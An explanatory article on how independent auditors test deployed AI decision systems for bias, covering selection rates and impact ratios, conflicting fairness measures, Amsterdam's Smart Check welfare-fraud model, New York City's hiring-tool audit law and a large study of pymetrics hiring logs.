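# Bias audits of deployed AI systems using realistic and simulated tests

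## What a bias audit of a deployed AI system is

A bias audit is a structured check, by people other than a system's builders, of whether the system treats groups of people differently without good reason. It covers systems already in use, such as software that ranks job applicants, flags benefit claims as suspicious, matches faces against a watchlist or scores people for a loan. Usually one organisation, the provider, makes and serves the model, and another, the deployer, uses it to make decisions about people. An auditor has to examine how the whole system behaves, because the deployer's instructions and cut-off scores can matter as much as the model.

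The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes a bias audit as an assessment of a system's input data and output decisions for unfair bias. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define "audit" more narrowly. An independent party must assess a specific, named target against stated expectations, for the purpose of accountability. This excludes abstract studies of fairness and tests of toy models that researchers trained themselves.

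A benchmark run before release usually doesn't meet that standard. The provider typically tests its own model on a fixed set of questions and reports a score, before any deployer has added its instructions or applicants. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), audits usually take place once a system is in use, so auditors can check whether it behaves as its developers claim. But Birhane and colleagues also count audits before and during deployment, as long as the auditors are separate from the engineers.

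A review of paperwork is a separate kind of audit, which the UK guide calls a compliance audit. It checks whether an organisation follows its own policies and the law. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, similarly distinguishes audits of a system's outputs from audits of how a company develops and manages the system. Auditors who examine the process can trace a bias to its source, such as training data that leaves some people out. But a company can complete all its paperwork and still use a tool that rejects too many qualified women. Mökander points to industrial safety audits, which can become box-ticking and create a false sense of security.

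### Protected characteristics, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected characteristic is a trait that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. In US employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, according to *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*, a briefing by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. Separate statutes cover age and disability.

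A system can still infer these traits from proxies after they are deleted from its input. A proxy is a feature, such as a postcode or a hobby, that reveals a protected characteristic without naming it. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested this on real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. They removed names, pronouns, titles and colleges, then trained a simple statistical model on what remained. The model could still predict an applicant's race and gender quite accurately, perhaps from past jobs or dialect. When a language model rated candidates using the redacted applications, the rating gaps between groups barely changed.

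Discrimination takes two forms. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, as when the same résumé scores lower under a woman's name. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others. For example, a minimum height requirement excludes more women than men without mentioning sex. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), another law firm's review, lists pre-employment tests and technology-based selection tools among the neutral practices that federal enforcers have challenged for disparate impact.

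An employer can defend a rule with a disparate impact by showing that the job calls for it. The test is set out in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, from the US agency for employment discrimination (EEOC, 2024). A procedure with a disparate impact generally counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, for instance with evidence that scores predict job performance. If two procedures work about equally well, the employer should use the one with the smaller impact. An audit that finds a disparate impact therefore provides only the first evidence in an inquiry into whether the procedure is discriminatory.

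The federal government has recently turned against the idea of disparate impact. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, and OPM (2026), the federal personnel office, then removed references to them from its own rules. The EEOC sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The Education Department now treats a school policy that disproportionately harms one group of students as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

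The guidelines are not statutes, however, and Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act's own disparate impact provisions still protect workers when an employer screens them with AI. New York City's audit law also relies on the same arithmetic.

### Selection rates, impact ratios and false positives

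Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, here 0.50 for men and 0.40 for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact and a ratio above 0.8 as no such evidence. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, a case the wording doesn't settle. Gaebler and colleagues describe the rule as flagging ratios of 80% or lower, which would include this one. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below the threshold on either reading.

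A difference of one woman is weak evidence in a sample this small. If the tool favoured neither sex, chance would still produce a gap at least as wide as 50 of 100 men against 40 of 100 women about one time in six. With 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the ratio is again 0.8, but chance would almost never produce a gap that wide. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

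The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool passes 98 of 100 men and 90 of 100 women, the impact ratio is 0.92, which looks acceptable, but women fail five times as often. The ratio also changes with the pass mark the deployer sets. Gaebler and colleagues had a language model rate 801 of the Texas applicants from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. With a pass mark of 4, white applicants passed more often, and with a pass mark of 3, the groups passed at nearly the same rate. Only the pass mark changed between these comparisons, though the estimates were imprecise.

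For systems that single people out for suspicion, the false positive rate matters more. This is the share of people flagged or matched among those who should not be. Suppose a fraud check runs on the same 200 applicants, of whom 90 men and 90 women are honest, and it flags 9 of the honest men and 18 of the honest women. The false positive rates are 9/90 = 10% for men and 18/90 = 20% for women. The denominator contains only honest people, so the auditor has to know who they are. Auditors can calculate selection rates without knowing this, which helps explain why selection rates are popular.

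### From fictitious résumés to algorithms

An auditor cannot tell from a low impact ratio alone whether the tool is biased or the two groups of applicants differ in their qualifications. Economists had the same problem when studying human employers, who see far more of an applicant than any survey records. Some researchers sent matched pairs of actors, one white and one from a minority group, to real job interviews. But coaching the actors on dress and dialect did not make them identical, and they knew the purpose of the study.

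Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used written applications instead, a method that British researchers had already tried. They sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They usually sent four résumés per advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose one in each pair to carry a Black-sounding name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people did not associate with the expected race.

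In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and applicants with Black-sounding names about 15. A white name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. Stronger résumés drew nearly 30% more callbacks than weaker ones when the name was white, but the gain was smaller when the name was Black. Because the names were randomly assigned to résumés, only the names can explain the difference. The experiment therefore measures how employers respond to names, and employers might infer social class as well as race from a name. To test this, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked at the education of mothers who had chosen each name and found that it had little relationship with callbacks.

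Economists call this design a correspondence experiment. The equivalent in a bias audit is the paired test, in which an auditor gives the same system two cases that are identical except for one personal detail. The test can be stricter for software than for employers. A recruiter who received the same résumé twice under two names would notice, but an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) cites as an advantage of such tests.

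Mökander traces AI auditing partly to these field experiments and dates its literature from *Auditing Algorithms* (2014) by Sandvig and colleagues. A well-known early example is Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of software that guesses gender from photographs. The software was much more accurate on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. Gaebler and colleagues applied the résumé experiment to language models. They made eight versions of each application, covering four racial groups and two genders, and had eight models rate them. The models scored women moderately higher than men and mostly scored minority candidates moderately higher than white ones, the reverse of the 2004 pattern. Other studies from the same period found gaps in the opposite direction, and newer models have since replaced all eight. The method is still useful, but the results may not hold for current models.

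### Auditors and their access

An internal auditor works for the company whose system is being tested, but on a separate team from the one that built it. A contracted auditor is a firm the company hires. An outside auditor, such as a university group, a newspaper or a campaigning organisation, has no contract with the company. Usage varies. Birhane and colleagues also call hired firms "internal", because a contract ties them to the company they audit, so the "independent auditors" of the EU's Digital Services Act are internal auditors in their vocabulary.

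Working under contract can give an auditor access inside the company, but the company often selects and pays the auditor, and Mökander cites the criticism that such audits are not independent enough. Outside auditors choose which systems to audit, usually on behalf of the people those systems affect. They struggle to get information, and once they publish, they risk retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods.

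What an auditor can find out depends heavily on their access to the system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort this access into levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, for example the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and the freedom to retrain it. Separately, an auditor may get what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers documentation, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results.

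Black-box testing is limited because no auditor can try every input, so the result depends on which inputs the auditor thinks of. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test cases can fix the answers to those cases alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* supports black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. Such access yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, regardless of how it works internally, while broader access can expose trade secrets or help attackers.

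A bias audit looks for unequal outputs, which an auditor with black-box access can observe directly, so lacking the model's weights is probably not the biggest limitation. Black-box access does not include the deployer's records of who applied and what happened to them. Querying the provider's public model also does not test the deployer's system, which has its own instructions and cut-offs.

### Four ways of testing

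Auditors can test a deployed system in four ways. Historical data, or records of real decisions, show how far outcomes differed between groups, but seldom why. The other methods use test data, which are cases the auditor creates or collects for the audit. Paired tests show whether changing one personal detail changes the result when everything else stays the same. They reveal little about proxies, which are other details that indicate a person's group. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a tool that deletes every name before scoring will pass a name-swapping test, but it may still give people lower scores because of proxies.

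To test a system under simulated conditions, an auditor uses scripted or AI-driven accounts that each behave like a person of a set description. These simulated users show how the system treats different people over a realistic course of use. Mökander describes an early case in which virtual agents imitated people using search engines so that researchers could follow the results over time. In open-ended search, experts probe the system without a fixed list of questions. They can find a bias that nobody had thought to test for, but they need one of the other methods to measure how common it is.

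## Choosing what to test and what counts as unfair

Before collecting any data, an auditor must decide which decision to examine, which harm to look for, which groups to compare, how to measure the difference between them, and how large a difference would require someone to act. Data scientists can settle a few of these questions alone. Most depend on what people consider fair, so answering them requires an ethicist and the people the system affects.

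Amsterdam faced all of these choices with Smart Check, a model meant to flag welfare applications for closer review. The city then let journalists examine what it had done. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and had the city run extra tests on data that the city could not legally share. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, adds interviews with the officials and their critics.

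### The decision and the harm

Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the city tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, an employee of that department first checked whether the application needed investigating. A colleague then investigated it, and someone in another department decided whether to pay. Staff could also refer applications that the model had let through.

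An auditor could therefore compare flags, investigations or refusals, and might get a different answer for each. A biased model may do little damage if the employees who check flags throw out the bad ones, but its bias will affect their decisions if they mostly trust the score. Testing the model alone can't distinguish these cases, and a test that ignores the 0.56 cut-off can't show who gets flagged. Employers must similarly choose whether to audit a hiring tool job by job, since pooling jobs can hide a gap or create one. Mapping the steps is technical work, but deciding which step matters most depends on where people are harmed.

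*The Fairness Handbook* (2022), the City of Amsterdam's manual for people who build and oversee its models, lists six kinds of harm. A system can withhold a benefit or opportunity, work less well for some groups, show too few of them, insult them, stereotype them, or judge them on things that should be irrelevant. With Smart Check, the main worry was the harm of being investigated. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be late in the meantime. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

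Missing a real error can also hurt the applicant, who may have to repay the money later and fall into debt. The city gave this as one reason for building the model. Weighing a needless home visit against a future debt is a value judgement, and welfare applicants know more about both than a data scientist does. Surveying the general public is a poor substitute for asking applicants. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics found that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical of automated welfare decisions.

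### Groups and combinations of groups

An audit can find bias only against the groups it compares. Amsterdam's bias analysis didn't compare applicants with and without children. Lighthouse Reports did, and found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often.

Combinations of traits are harder to test. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. More generally, *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites 2018 work by Kearns and colleagues showing that an audit of a few subgroups can miss unfairness to others. Lighthouse's figures cover one trait at a time, so they can't show whether de Zwart was right about Smart Check.

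Testing every combination of traits isn't a solution, because the groups become too small. Five yes-or-no traits make 32 combinations. Smart Check's live pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, or about 50 per combination. If the model wrongly flagged a tenth of those 50, each comparison would rest on about five people. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a related problem with some common measures. They report the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups, however small those groups are, so a handful of people can determine the result.

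The auditor should therefore decide in advance which combinations of characteristics matter and set a minimum group size for each. The City of Amsterdam advises its teams to consult experts on the population first, then plot where the model's errors cluster. Deciding who most needs protection is a value judgement within limits set by law, but a statistician should assess whether the data can support a given comparison.

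### Why the measures conflict

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and that 200 people in A and 100 in B have cases that merit investigation. A tool catches 80% of these cases in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. In group A it flags 160 people correctly and 80 wrongly, 240 in all. In group B it flags 80 correctly and 90 wrongly, 170 in all.

Auditors can calculate correctly and still disagree about whether this tool is fair, because they compare different rates. One who compares error rates will call it fair, because an honest person has a 10% chance of being flagged in either group. One who compares flag rates will say it is harder on group A, where it flags 24% of people, compared with 17% in group B. One who compares how often flags are correct will say it is harder on group B, where 47% of flags are correct, compared with 67% in group A.

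Better tuning doesn't remove the conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains it with an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017, which holds for any system that sorts people into flagged and not flagged:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group whose cases merit investigation. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of real cases that the tool misses. For group A, the formula gives 0.2/0.8 × 0.33/0.67 × 0.8 = 0.10, as expected.

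Suppose the auditor wants flags in group B to be as reliable as those in group A, with two thirds correct, while the tool still catches 80 of the 100 real cases. It can then wrongly flag only 40 of the 900 honest people in group B, or 4.4%. Honest people in group A still have a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, more than twice as high. All of these measures can be equal across groups only if the base rates are the same or the tool makes no mistakes.

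Equal flag rates also conflict with equal error rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 33% and 10%. A system that catches 70% of real cases and wrongly flags 30% of the others flags 43% of the first group and 34% of the second. To flag 30% of both groups and still catch 70% of real cases, it has to wrongly flag 10% of the others in the first group and 26% in the second. One setting in the example satisfies both standards, but it flags 30% of people at random, whether or not they merit it.

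With real data, too, whether a model counts as unfair depends on the measure. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes attempts to correct models in eight fields. For one model of student outcomes, a correction designed to equalise error rates cut the gap in those rates by 64%, while a separate correction designed to equalise selection rates cut that gap by only 9%. A loan model had predicted default nearly three times as often for low-income borrowers. After correction, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, which brought the ratio to 0.97, close to equality.

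### Choosing a measure

No system can satisfy every fairness measure, so auditors should choose measures based on what happens to the people the system selects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests comparing groups on missed cases when a screening test only leads to a second look, and on false positive rates when the result is detention, because each false positive is a person held for no reason. For a risk score that a doctor reads, a given score should mean the same risk in every group.

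The City of Amsterdam adopted a decision tree from the University of Chicago's Aequitas toolkit to choose what counts as unfair. Users first decide whether they care about unequal selection or unequal errors. If they choose errors, they ask whether they trust the labels, meaning the records of which past cases were really positive, and then whether the system punishes people or helps them. The worst error is missing someone in need if the system helps people, and wrongly flagging someone if it punishes them. For a system that punishes, users must also choose whether to divide each group's wrong flags by all its members, its flagged members, or its innocent members.

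For Smart Check, the city divided by everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly, and it thought that dividing by the number of flags said more about efficiency than about harm. Its choice also has a practical advantage, because nobody needs to know how many of the unflagged applicants were really in the clear. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's original model:

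| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate they were 70% more likely, and by the last measure Dutch applicants were worse off. The city's measure shows a smaller gap than the false positive rate because, as the table implies, about 60% of non-Dutch applicants had been labelled as meriting investigation, against 47% of Dutch applicants, so the model could wrongly flag a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

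The results then depend on those labels, which came from the judgement of city staff. The city admitted that the labelling was partly subjective. If staff were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the flags counted as correct were also wrong, and the harm is greater than the table shows. The handbook's claim that the labels in most datasets can be trusted seems too generous for a fraud model.

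The names of the measures also cause confusion. The handbook labels the formula for the flag rate "positive predictive value", which normally means the share of flags that are correct. An audit plan should define each fraction in words, so that the ethicist, the data scientist and the applicants all know what they are agreeing to.

### The first test, the correction and the live pilot

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. In 2022 it ran the model on applications from the previous year, and staff re-examined the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

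The city also measured the bias of its human caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing them. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Overall, the original model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data. When they tested the model again, it wrongly flagged almost the same share of people in both groups. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city claimed in the Algorithm Register that the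 model treated people more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The team's correction, which adjusted for nationality alone, widened the gap in false positive rates between parents and other applicants. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Equality on every measure at once is mathematically impossible, but several gaps can still narrow together. In the table above, flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would tend to narrow the first three gaps and widen only the last. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole, in which less bias on one measure always means more on another.

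In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on live applications, and the bias shifted to different groups. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged these groups more often. The model flagged more people for investigation than before, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse suspects that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse found the shift in bias harder to explain.

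The city, however, reports on Openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts may be closer on bias than they look, because the pilot was small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a tenth of all applicants, a 22% gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five.

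### Deciding in advance what result requires action

The Smart Check team knew that the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the team could not rule out unintended discrimination. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that they could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating, but he wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city council backed the alderman the following April.

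The condition doesn't seem to have included a number, and no test on a sample can prove that a system doesn't discriminate. An audit can show only that a gap is probably smaller than some limit, so somebody has to choose the limit. In 2022 the City of Amsterdam knew of no widely accepted way to choose one, and it advised teams to work out a limit for each system with the people involved rather than copy the American four-fifths rule.

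The handbook is inconsistent about when the group should set its limits. In one passage the group sets them after seeing the results, but in the step-by-step plan at the end it sets them first. The plan's order is better, because once people know the results, those who want the system can argue for a limit that it passes, and its opponents can argue for one that it fails.

A usable limit has to specify the measure, the groups, the size of the gap, the number of cases needed and the consequence. For Smart Check, the limit could have been to suspend the model if the share of people wrongly flagged was more than two percentage points higher for women than for men, or the reverse. A statistician can then work out how long the pilot must run. The city would have needed about 3,500 men and 3,500 women, more than four times the number of applicants in the pilot, to have an 80% chance of detecting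 a difference between 9% and 11% at the usual significance level.

How large a gap to tolerate and what to do when the result is unclear are both value judgements. Amsterdam stopped when its results were unclear, whereas under the US hiring guidelines a low impact ratio based on a few people may not count against the employer. The city also had to choose whether to compare the model with perfect equality or with the caseworkers it would replace. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant whom the journalists interviewed, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff.

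### Whether the audit succeeded

The testing seems to have worked. Amsterdam found a bias, corrected it, checked the result on real applications and stopped after fewer than 1,600 of them. It also learned that its caseworkers were biased. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. But Amsterdam's analysts were testing their own employer's system, so only Lighthouse's later analysis was independent.

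Others think the project should never have started. The city presented its plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, before the first bias test, the council told the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that the city was using people's data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also thought screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and carried on, with approval from its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. Members of the elected city council heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. De Koning doubts the whole Participation Council would ever have supported the idea.

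In early November 2023, De Zwart also advised the city to end the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that the city hadn't shown the project was necessary or useful enough to justify that risk.

A bias audit could have helped with only part of this. It can measure what happens when a model uses age, but even a model with no disparities would still have processed every applicant's data to find a small number of frauds. Whether that was acceptable was a political question, which the city could have put to the elected council before building anything. The critics seem to be right about this, however well the testing went.

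Their objection about hidden combinations of traits applies equally to people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping it also meant going back to the caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said the council had always called the old process discriminatory. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center article.

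## Measuring bias in records of real decisions

Amsterdam's pilot produced fewer than 1,600 decisions before the city stopped it. A hiring tool that many employers share can produce millions, and the company that runs it often keeps records of them. These records, also called historical data, show what happened to real people under the settings in use at the time. The arithmetic for comparing groups is simple, and auditors are more likely to make mistakes before they reach it, when they choose which decisions to count together and how to handle people whose group nobody recorded.

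### Decision logs and group labels

The auditor first asks for a log with one row per decision. Each row should hold the date, the job, the model version, the score, the cut-off and the tool's recommendation, plus what a human then decided, if that was recorded. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) used a log from the hiring company pymetrics. It ended with the recommendation, so they couldn't see whom employers interviewed or hired. Before calculating anything, they removed duplicates, applications without a score, and test models that had never assessed a real applicant.

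Every row then needs a group label, ideally from the applicants themselves. According to Brown (2026), in *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, a vendor can get such labels by arranging for its clients to share data from their recruitment systems, or by asking applicants for permission to use their data in bias tests. Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, reports that vendors more often arrive with little or no demographic data. They can then try to infer each person's group from other information, or run the audit on test data.

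Inferred group labels tend to hide bias. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a tool passes 50% of group A and 30% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.6. An auditor guesses people's groups from their names and gets 30% of each group wrong. Of the people labelled A, 70% are really in A and 30% are in B, so 44% of them pass. Of those labelled B, 36% pass. The measured ratio is 0.82, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, so the auditor would miss a severe gap. Random labelling errors always shrink the measured gap, though fewer errors shrink it less.

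New York City doesn't accept inferred labels in the bias audits it requires of employers, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

### The calculation New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an independent auditor to test automated hiring and promotion tools for disparate impact. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the department that enforces the law, explains how to calculate that impact. An employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old.

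For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for each racial and ethnic category, and for every combination of sex and race or ethnicity. With the seven racial and ethnic categories in the department's example, this gives 23 ratios (2 + 7 + 14). The auditor must also state how many people had no recorded category. If a category makes up less than 2% of the data, the auditor may leave out its ratio but must explain why and still give its size and selection rate.

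Some tools give only scores and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above the median. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The median may be far from the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The required ratio is 1.0, which indicates equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend measuring the gap at every point in the range of scores.

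The auditor must use historical data unless there is too little for what the department calls a "statistically significant bias audit". The department has not defined that phrase, which is confusing because statistical significance applies to gaps rather than audits. It is more useful to check whether the log holds enough people to reveal a gap that matters. An auditor needs about 390 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40%.

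The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer has to publish a summary of the results, but this law doesn't require it to change the tool if the results are bad. Other discrimination laws still apply.

### Separating a gap from chance

The usual check on whether chance could explain a gap is the two-proportion z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the standard error, roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce. If z is 1.96 or more, chance would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, less than 5% of the time.

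New York's rule doesn't require this test, but the department's example shows why auditors should run it. The imaginary tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%). The impact ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the gap of 0.081 between the selection rates has a standard error of 0.031, so z is 2.6, and chance would produce such a gap less than one time in 100.

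In that example, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.79. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and comparing their selection rate with that of white men, the most selected group, gives a z of only 0.9. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor who looked only at the ratios would pursue the weaker of the two findings.

Auditors who run hundreds of these tests will find some significant gaps by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor flags, usually to 5%. For each test, the auditor calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With five tests and a 5% limit, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.01, the second at most 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. The auditor finds the largest p-value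 that meets its limit and flags that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

Suppose the five p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. The first three count as significant. The fourth would have been significant as a single test, but it is above its limit of 0.04.

### How pooling hides bias

An auditor also has to decide which decisions belong in the same calculation. Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs:

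| | Group X passes | Group Y passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Job B | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job has a large gap, with a z of 2.9, but the pooled figures show none. Pooling therefore hides the disadvantage to members of X who applied for job A.

Pooling jobs can also create a gap. Suppose the model for job C accepts 80% of applicants from each group and the model for job D accepts 20%. If 80 of 100 people in group Y apply for C, 80 of 100 in group X apply for D, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled selection rates are 68% for Y and 32% for X. The ratio is 0.47, although neither model favoured either group.

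The federal hiring guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job, but New York City lets auditors combine records from several employers. The department doesn't require those employers to have used the tool for the same type of position. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. In the department's worked example, the auditor appears to add all the employers' applicants together, and Bommasani and colleagues criticise the example for blurring the distinctions between employers.

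When the data is split by job, only very large gaps are statistically significant for jobs with few applicants. If 10 of 15 men and 5 of 15 women pass, the women's pass rate is half the men's, but z is only 1.8, so the difference isn't significant. Auditors should still calculate the figures for each job, and treat a job with few applicants as untested rather than fair.

### The pymetrics study

Applicants to pymetrics's clients played 12 or 16 short online games, which measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its own database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1. Bommasani and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations, as pymetrics advised, although some clients divided the scores into three or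 five bands. Employers averaged about 2,400 applications per position, so the researchers assume that people who weren't recommended were very likely to be rejected.

The log covers December 2018 to December 2022 and contains 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. With all applications pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The pooled ratios for other racial groups were also above 0.8. The company's researchers had published a similar pooled analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

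Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications going to those positions |
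|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 | 82 | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 | 47 | 14.74% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 46 | 6 | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 | 4 | 0.82% |

After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 10.62% of the positions tested had an adverse impact on Black applicants. Those positions received more than a quarter of all applications from Black people, and 30.70% of Black applicants had applied to at least one of them. If the models for the affected positions had recommended every group at the same rate as the group selected most often, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

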